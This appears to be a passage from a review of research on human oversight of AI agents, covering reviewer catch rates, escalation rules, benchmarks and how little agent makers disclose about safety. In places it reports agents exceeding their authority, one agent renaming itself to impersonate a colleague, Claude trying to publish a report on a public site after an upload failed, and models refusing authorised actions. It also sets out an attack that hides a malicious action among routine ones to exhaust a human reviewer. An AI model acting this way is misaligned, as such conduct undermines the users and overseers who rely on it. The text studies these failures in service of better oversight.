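Someone reviewing finished work has more time than someone answering a prompt, and can test the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build six short Python functions with a coding agent. Participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions described these checks as covering only basic functionality.

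The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one stated requirement but still passed the checks.

Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In a scheduling task, the code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room, and only one of 12 fixed it. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to coding errors beyond the six defects tested.

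Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had caught the defect or not (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session), so an employer would learn almost nothing about whether reviewers had caught a defect by asking how confident they were.

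Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether a participant had caught the defect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed. People may have some sense of when they are checking less carefully than usual, even if their confidence does not reflect it.

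Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each review got. Of the 43 misses:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

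To find the defect in the billing task, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it. Participants often asked the agent to "check the code" instead of working out the refund test. Most participants who missed a defect were therefore looking for problems, but with checks that could not find it.

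Halfway through, participants saw how their first three functions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. A larger share of their checks targeted the relevant requirement, though they did not check more often. This suggests that showing reviewers the errors they missed may help, but the improvement could also have come from practice, since every participant received the feedback.

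A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, reliable agents pose a particular problem, because their reviewers will rarely see a visible failure to alert them.

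### Whether a clearer display helps

If people look at the wrong evidence, a better display might direct them to the right evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for the user. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a written log of its actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

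In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but did not intervene, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

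The second study compared three summaries of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with linked evidence, and a "specification" of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because an agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible.

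For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
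| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy is less useful than it looks because it came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also made them more confident in the errors they missed.

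The study had 12 participants, too few to measure any of these differences precisely. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

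Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's green ticks may have misled people, which could explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent had logged it as met, even when it was not. Ticks based on an independent check might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

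### Watching the agent as it runs

Watching an agent gives a person the chance to step in before it finishes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or a registration page that hides the option to continue without an account. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others by watching recordings of it. Letting a recording continue counted as approval and skipping it counted as disagreement, so participants were on the loop, though they could not correct the agent's course.

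In Tang and colleagues' results table, the share of people who avoided the manipulation was higher with supervision in ten of the 16 designs, the same in four and lower in two. But they write that supervision reduced people's susceptibility in 14 designs. Each percentage in the table is based on roughly a dozen people.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the people. When run without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs. Supervised avoidance was above 90% for those 11, but there the supervisor mostly had to leave a sound decision alone. In the other five, Operator stopped and asked the user what to do, so the person's judgement mattered most. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates under supervision, from 25% for unnecessary registration to 82% for a confusingly worded question. In four of the five, supervisors still did better than people working alone,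 so a pause by the agent may help somewhat.

People also noticed less when they supervised an agent. Participants said they noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess the agent's reasons, which left them less attention for the website.

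Warnings might help people notice more. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds in an online experiment with 303 people. Participants used agents for jobs such as choosing a candidate or booking a trip, without knowing that the researchers had manipulated the agents to mislead them. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and still only 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

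The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are only approximate. Some people would probably have answered "unsure" about an honest agent too, but the experiment cannot show how many because every participant had a manipulated one.

The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. It raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6% to 40% in cover-letter tasks and from 10% to 50% in web searches, but only from 8% to 15% in travel bookings and from 9% to 15% in email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user can check a letter by reading it, but has to search for a fare again to find out whether the agent misstated it.

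Alerts meant to prompt checking could also reassure people who did not check. Participants who missed the problem often reported more trust in the agent after seeing the warnings, and some explained that a system with warnings must be well protected. The green ticks in Magentic-UI may have had the same effect.

### Three reasons for missing an error

These experiments show three different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. In the invoice example, any of the three would lead the clerk to pay the forged invoice.

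Some reviewers approve without looking, like the clerk who clicks "approve" without reading the account number. They need fewer prompts, a well-timed interruption, or relief from routine approvals. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests this kind of failure, but the experiment recorded only the final answer, so its results don't distinguish testers who read the command and misjudged it from those who never read it. Response times would help to separate the two. In *Looks Fine to Me*, only six of the 43 missed silent defects involved no checking beyond the compulsory step.

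**Looking at the wrong evidence.** The clerk carefully compares the payment with the attached invoice, but the account numbers match because the fraudster wrote the invoice. A clerk told to be more careful would only compare the same two numbers more carefully. The clerk needs evidence that neither the agent nor the fraudster supplied, such as the account the company paid last year. For code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software show which requirements the automatic checks leave untested. They did not try this, but it addresses the largest group of misses in their study, the 23 reviews that made only general checks.

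The evidence also has to be easy to obtain. Interruptions helped little with travel bookings and email, probably because checking still took a lot of work. If the prompt for a payment showed last year's account number beside the new one, the clerk could compare them in a second.

**Lacking the knowledge to judge.** The clerk sees that the account number has changed but does not know that this is a common sign of fraud, and approves the payment. Either someone with the relevant knowledge has to review the payment, or the clerk has to learn what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers), but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so frequent users of agents are not necessarily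 good reviewers.

People may not know that they lack the knowledge to check an agent's work. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. One participant accepted the code once the tests passed, though they said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." An agent makes this more likely because it lets people produce work they could not have written and cannot fully check.

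In Li and colleagues' experiment, technical professionals did no better than other users at noticing a problem. Under the single notice, 6.8% of the professionals and 9.6% of the others noticed one. Li and colleagues conclude that experts can be more vulnerable, but a gap of three percentage points between groups of this size could easily be chance. The result is compatible with the programming study, because expertise seems to help when it covers the particular fault. Someone who knows how to judge code may still have no idea that an attacker has tampered with the agent that wrote it.

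The three failures can overlap. A person who does not know what could go wrong tends to make only general checks, so some of those 23 reviews may have failed because the reviewer lacked that knowledge. An employer who plants a known error should therefore ask reviewers who miss it what they looked at before deciding whether they need a break, a better prompt or training.

People sometimes catch serious problems in real projects. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes to accept, rejected an agent's malicious code. This case is more realistic than most of the experiments because maintainers know their own code and have a reason to protect it. But it is only one case, so it doesn't show how many other maintainers would have accepted the code.

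### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments measured how well professionals oversee agents on their own work. Anthropic's testers were professionals working on someone else's project, and participants in the other studies worked on tasks researchers set. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied real work, but only through interviews.

A decisive study would follow developers on their own projects for several months. The researchers would occasionally replace a permission prompt with one for a dangerous command, which the software would not run even if approved, or add a defect to finished code and remove it before release. Developers would consent to this in advance but not know when it would happen. They would be unusually watchful at first, so the later months would be the most informative.

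The planted faults would have to be rare. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, developers would soon learn to expect trouble and would catch a larger share of faults than they do in ordinary work. Keeping the faults rare means the study needs many developers or a long time. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes almost 400 planted faults. A hundred developers who each received one a week would see that many in about a month, but the study would need more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

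The researchers would also need to count how often developers refused ordinary commands. Otherwise, a group that had become suspicious of everything would appear very good at spotting danger. Some refusals would be justified, so a colleague who knew the project would have to judge a sample of them.

Researchers would randomly assign developers to receive either ordinary prompts or redesigned ones of the kind that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Recording how long people took and what they opened before answering would help show why they missed a fault. Developers should also keep their own settings and standing instructions, because the interviews showed that much of their oversight is preventive, and a study that counted only their answers to prompts would leave it out.

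If developers caught most of the planted faults with the redesigned prompts but few with the ordinary ones, there would be a strong case for redesigning the reviewer's job. If they caught about one in seven with either type of prompt, even with their own databases at risk, relying on people to approve individual commands would be very hard to defend.

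## When an agent should stop and ask a person

Reviewers miss many dangerous actions, and in Anthropic's experiment they missed more late in a session. Oversight therefore depends heavily on which actions reach a person. Under escalation, an agent passes selected actions or questions to a person and carries out its other actions on its own. People who want humans to decide on consequential actions and people who want automated review both rely on escalation, but they disagree about how often an agent should ask.

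### The usual triggers and how they fail

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, lists some common signals for halting an agent: the action involves sensitive data, the action is irreversible, or the agent's confidence is below a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule with similar triggers, under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The textbook also advises escalating when a task falls outside the agent's defined scope. Because any one condition is enough, one trigger can catch a case that another misses, but each trigger can also add false alarms.

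Irreversible actions are hard to list because whether an action can be undone depends on circumstances. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, including a command that permanently deletes a folder of downloaded software packages. That deletion is harmless because the developer can download the packages again. Reversible actions can also do damage if nobody notices them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. An administrator could have changed the name back in seconds, so a list of irreversible actions would probably not have included the renaming.

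A spending limit catches large payments but misses harm spread over small ones. If the company in the invoice example holds payments above 500 euros, a fraudster can send ten invoices for 480 euros each and still collect 4,800. A monthly limit per supplier would help, unless the fraudster uses several names. Other harms, such as leaking a customer's medical records, have no obvious price to compare with a limit.

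An agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain will not ask when it is confident and wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooks such evidence is unlikely to report low confidence. The researchers used a language model to annotate the runs. They included only failures, so the figures do not show how often agents act on contrary evidence overall.

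Policy limits cover only what someone wrote down, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits. An agent that has to infer the limits can also be too strict. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark called AgentBoundary found that models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. Auto mode also uses limits as a trigger, but it returns to manual approval only after the agent has been blocked repeatedly.

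### Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for escalation from two costs. Suppose the agent's decision is right with probability *p*, a wrong action costs *w*, and asking a person costs *a* in time and effort. Acting without asking then costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, so the agent should ask whenever

*p* < 1 − *a* / *w*.

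If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure. If a clerk's review of a payment costs 5 euros and a wrong payment costs 4,800, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure, so in practice it should nearly always ask.

The rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If the person catches only a share *k* of the agent's mistakes and never rejects a good decision, the threshold becomes 1 − *a* / (*k* × *w*). At the early catch rate of 17% in Anthropic's experiment, asking would never be worthwhile when a mistake costs only four times as much as asking, but it would still be worthwhile for the 4,800-euro payment unless the agent was about 99.4% sure. A careless reviewer therefore weakens the case for requiring approval for routine actions much more than for expensive ones.

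The agent also has to estimate *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models do this badly. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

The models differed greatly in how readily they escalated, even when the prompt told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. The prompts in this comparison did not state a cost, so neither threshold was wrong. But a company that replaced one model with the other could change how often its agent asked for help without changing any rule.

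Instructions helped somewhat. When the prompt stated that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and GPT-5-mini had more room to reason, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training brought a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, close to 100%, including on a kind of decision it had not trained on. However, the prompt still supplied the expected accuracy, *p*. Without it, the model made up a value and its score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the rule, but a real agent would seldom have a reliable value of *p* to use.

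### What people add in HAS-Bench

Any rule for escalation assumes that a person's involvement improves the result. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, published in July, tested this on 397 tasks in six domains: retail, telecoms and airline customer service, research, coding, and bargaining. They define five levels of human involvement:

- **A1:** the agent works alone.
- **A2:** the agent asks for input only at key points.
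- **A3:** the person and the agent work as equal partners.
- **A4:** the person leads and the agent assists.
- **A5:** the person stays in control throughout.

The experiments covered A1, A3 and A4. People could take part by supplying missing information before the agent committed to something (clarification), correcting a draft or partial result (feedback), or approving, vetoing or taking over an action (control).

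Across five agent models, moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of tasks passed by an average of 8.4 percentage points and the task score, which gives partial credit, by 11.5 points. GPT-4.1 had the largest gains, both on research tasks. With a person involved, it recovered 17 of the 26 research tasks it had failed alone (65.4%), and its task score rose by 36.7 points. Averaged over the six domains, GPT-4.1 recovered 28.1% of its failures, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B recovered only 0.5%, so an agent has to be capable enough to use the help.

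The tasks also favour human involvement. Wu and colleagues adapted them so that a person would have something to contribute. In the customer-service domains, the user holds information that the agent needs, so an agent that cannot ask is bound to fail some tasks. The gains in those domains show the value of getting missing information, not of having someone check the agent's actions.

To test safety, Wu and colleagues used 35 tasks in which some actions required a person's authorisation. Moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of tasks with no unauthorised action by 26.9 points on average. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the share was 51% with clarification alone, 54% with feedback alone, 100% with control alone and 97% with all three. These figures support enforcing approval in software rather than relying on conversation. But a task counted as safe if a person had approved every protected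 action, so someone who approved every request without judging it would also have scored 100%.

Wu and colleagues tested A4 only on coding and research, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| | A1: agent alone | A3: equal partners | A4: person leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks passed | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Coding task score | 54.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 |
| Research tasks passed | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
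| Research task score | 40.7 | 77.3 | 82.7 |

The returns diminished sharply in research but hardly at all in coding. Across the two domains, moving from A3 to A4 led the agent to pass 27 tasks it had failed at A3 and fail 13 it had passed. In research, it gained eight tasks and lost seven. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it. In their version of A4, the person supplied prepared information only once, at a fixed point. Someone who was really leading the work could have waited for a better moment.

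The most useful form of help depended on the problem. The next table shows the share of its failed tasks that GPT-4.1 recovered when only some channels were available.

| Problem | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks information | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| There is a hidden requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people want different things | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
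| The work needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes partway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

Control alone was never the most effective way to rescue a failed task. When a task had hidden requirements, a question before the agent started work helped more than a correction afterwards. Feedback worked better when people had to see a draft to know what was wrong with it. Some of the groups were very small. The percentages in the last row appear to come from only nine failed tasks, so the difference between 44% and 33% would be one task.

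### What simulated people cannot show

GPT-4.1 simulated the humans in the main experiments, and it was also the default judge of the results and the agent in the most detailed comparisons. Wu and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with other models simulating the humans. Real people checked a sample of the scenarios for realism, but none acted as partners in the tasks.

HAS-Bench tests agents with a simulated person who is always attentive and available, so it can't show how much a real person would help when busy with other work or bored after 50 prompts. The researchers could have instructed the simulated person to become careless, but the results would then have reflected that instruction. The measured gains are not strictly an upper limit, because real experts may also know things that the script leaves out.

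Wu and colleagues varied how the simulated person interacted while keeping the task, the information and the authority the same. The pass rate changed by up to 21.8 points in coding, 33.4 in research and 63.0 in bargaining, but by less than seven in customer service. In coding and bargaining, those differences were larger than GPT-4.1's gain from having a partner at all. A company could therefore get very different results from the same agent and escalation rules, depending on who answers.

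### Whether agents recognise what they need to ask

HAS-Bench concentrates on what happens when help is available, while *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they need help. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They put three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". To pass, an agent had to resolve every gap by asking.

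The models passed 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions using Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps that an agent asks about) and precision (the share of its questions that are relevant). Ask-F1 is low if either is low, so an agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores 14.5%.

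The models failed in different ways on the database tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14.0% of the gaps, though 55.3% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59.2% of the gaps, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant. A company would need to get the first model to ask about more of the gaps and the second to ask more relevant questions.

Many gaps became visible only after the work began. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Confirming the goal and scope at the start, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, would therefore miss most of these gaps.

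The April scores are already out of date. A later ranking by Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, puts Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra third with 65.32. Scale Labs tracks both Ask-F1 and the share of tasks passed in three attempts, and the leading score is well above the best April result on either measure. Models can evidently learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues had shown this on a small scale by training a model with a reward based on Ask-F1, which improved both its questions and its pass rate. But the "human" in HiL-Bench is another language model, which returns a stored answer if the question matches a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". An agent can therefore score well by learning to find gaps, without learning how to deal with a colleague who is busy, unsure or mistaken.

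An agent may need to ask a person for information or for permission, and *DelegationBench* measures the two separately against a human reference. It finds that models ask less often when they act than their own judgements of the same scenarios suggest. Asking a model in advance when it would seek approval is therefore a poor test of what it will do.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 13.9% in runs with a consultation and 21.7% in runs without one. This difference may overstate the effect of asking, because models that ask more may also be more careful in other ways. The 13.9% rate also shows that asking one question doesn't guarantee an agent will stay within its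 authority for the rest of the task.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that relies less on fixed triggers. An action rests on certain claims, and each must reach one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

- The agent has seen that the claim is true.
- The user has settled it or explicitly authorised the action.
- The agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone.

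An agent that pays an invoice assumes, among other things, that the company has not already paid it, that the account belongs to the printing firm, and that the owner wants to pay now. It can check the first assumption in the payment records without asking anyone, but it should ask if the account number has changed. Telling the owner afterwards would be enough for a calendar entry but too late for a bank transfer. This standard would avoid many needless prompts, but the agent still has to recognise what it is assuming, and HiL-Bench suggests that models have often failed to do so.

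### When asking more protects less

Turan offers a model in which additional approval requests can make an agent less safe. A guard, meaning an automated reviewer that scores each action's risk, allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. If the person never made mistakes, sending more actions could only catch more danger. Turan instead assumes that the reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. After *n* reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

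*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the 125 labelled actions through this model at different thresholds:

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the person sees everything |
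|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too little lets the guard's own mistakes through, while escalating too much uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions and leaves them less alert when a dangerous one arrives. The extra harmless actions would do no damage if the reviewer could see the riskiest ones first, but an agent's requests arrive in the order of its work.

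An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions if the guard escalated 88% of them. If the guard escalated 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 routine actions. After about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time under either policy.

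This is a modelling result, as Turan stresses, so the 64% figure is not a recommendation for any real system. Asking less helps in the model because attention is assumed to decline, and nobody measured that decline in people reviewing agents. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early on. The best share of actions to escalate also depends on the guard, which was weak on these deliberately difficult actions.

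Turan's labels are also open to dispute. A language model judged the actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the three agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real people may agree more or less than that, but a company has to decide which actions it considers dangerous before it can calculate how often they get through.

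### A worked example with ten harmful actions

The tradeoff fits into a simple formula:

harmful actions stopped = harmful actions × share shown to a person × catch rate at that workload

Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions among many harmless ones. The catch rates of 5% and 17% below come from Anthropic's tester experiment, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Share of harmful actions shown | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
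|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% (borrowed: after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 |
| 80% | 17% (borrowed: early in a session) | 1.4 |
| 80% | 60% (assumed: a better prompt or reviewer) | 4.8 |

In the second row, the person sees fewer requests but stops almost three times as many harmful actions as in the first, even though two of the ten never reach anyone. At these catch rates, showing only selected requests works better than showing everything if the selection includes more than about 29% of the harmful actions (5 divided by 17). A fairly poor filter could include that many, provided it removed enough harmless prompts to keep the reviewer alert.

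But even a perfect filter would stop only 1.7 of the ten harmful actions if the catch rate stayed at 17%. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the higher catch rate, and no experiment has shown that a redesigned prompt can raise it to 60% for real developers. The formula also assumes that fewer prompts would restore the early catch rate, which the tester experiment did not show. It counts every harmful action equally, so a filter that missed only the worst one would score too well.

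### What human review costs

Escalation also uses paid working time. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, proposes comparing agents by how much human review they need to reach a required level of reliability.

Researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and a clinician reviewed answers with confidence below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and checked it on the other half. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

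That is 96 extra reviews per thousand audits for GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to Sonnet 5's confidence, which better separated right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. A confidence trigger can therefore be useful even though models are often overconfident, but its value must be measured for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, and the procedure sent all its cases to a person.

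No clinicians took part in these reviews. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that a reviewer would resolve 90% of the escalated cases correctly, and calculated how far this rate could fall before each system stopped qualifying. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, which needs fewer reviews, and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians were right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5 would still qualify.

The exact percentages are less stable than they look. Two other models had identical accuracy, but the one with more informative confidence scores needed a person to review 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other, because it had no suitable threshold near the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. At a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of cases, but this was a result of the method. The researchers added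 a safety margin of five percentage points when choosing thresholds, which raised the target to 90%, the success rate they had assumed for the reviewer.

Companies often limit how many steps an agent can run before a person intervenes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agents in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 other agents or similar systems. Of the 60 practitioners who answered the survey question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewees attributed the limits to the complexity of the problems, unpredictable planning and response time.

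A step limit is easy to enforce and needs no estimate of risk, but it applies regardless of what the agent is doing. It can interrupt an agent after ten harmless searches, yet allow a damaging action at the third step. Most of the interviewed teams reduced that danger by fixing the sequence of tasks in advance, and some gave the agent read-only access. Delays of minutes or hours often mattered little, because 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background.

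The survey ran from July to October 2025 and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks. Agents can now work for much longer without help, so its figures describe how cautious teams were at the time and do not show that ten steps is a safe limit. Some of the interviewed teams sent low-confidence answers to experts, as in the clinical audits, and also had people review a random sample of the answers that the software rated highly, to catch confident mistakes.

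## Whether human oversight is tested alone or with other safeguards

Human oversight usually works alongside other safeguards, which might have stopped the same actions that a person catches. The person's catch rate is therefore not enough to work out how much harm the person prevents. Measuring that requires testing the safeguards together.

### What each kind of test can prove

Suppose the company in the invoice example collects 100 forged invoices to find out whether its clerk's approvals are worth the delay. The company also has a permission rule that allows payments only to accounts on an approved list.

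The company could test the clerk alone by showing the clerk all 100 forged payments and counting the refusals. If the clerk refuses 60, the catch rate is 60% for this clerk, this prompt and these forgeries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured oversight this way when they asked people to judge Magentic-UI's answers. Such a test can show that people miss a lot, but not what they add to the other safeguards, because the rule might have stopped the same 60 payments without the clerk.

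A comparison puts the same payments through another safeguard. Suppose the rule also stops 60. Together, the clerk and the rule could stop anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on how many forgeries they both catch. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected total would be 84, since the clerk would catch 60% of the 40 that the rule missed. A company can't work out the actual total from the two scores alone, but it can count the overlap if it records both results for each invoice.

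Even that count assumes that the clerk works the same way whether or not the rule exists. A clerk who knows about the rule may check less carefully, or more carefully because the rule has removed the tedious cases. A combined test removes the assumption by measuring the safeguards separately and together. Some clerks work with the rule, some work without it, and some payments go through the rule with no clerk.

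The agent's behaviour can change as well. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A test that scores isolated commands would miss this sequence, because Claude attempted the dangerous step only after a harmless one had failed.

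Zhu and Cai attribute any reported result to a system, *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), made up of the model, the harness, the environment and the user or institution that delegates the task. By this reasoning, adding an automated reviewer to the harness creates a different system, and the catch rate measured without it may no longer hold. An automated reviewer can greatly change the person's job. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the sandbox left 720 that needed approval, and after the automated reviewer had handled those, only three ended in a question to the user. A person who catches a certain share of problems among 720 requests may not catch the same share among three.

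Some of the experiments already described come close to a combined test. HAS-Bench tested different kinds of human involvement separately and together, but with simulated people. Ji and colleagues compared auto mode to having no permission checks, but did not include a human reviewer. Yan put a model's filter in front of some participants and not others, but had no group in which the model decided alone.

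### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's risks and tests) for the agent itself, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and of those 13, only the same four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

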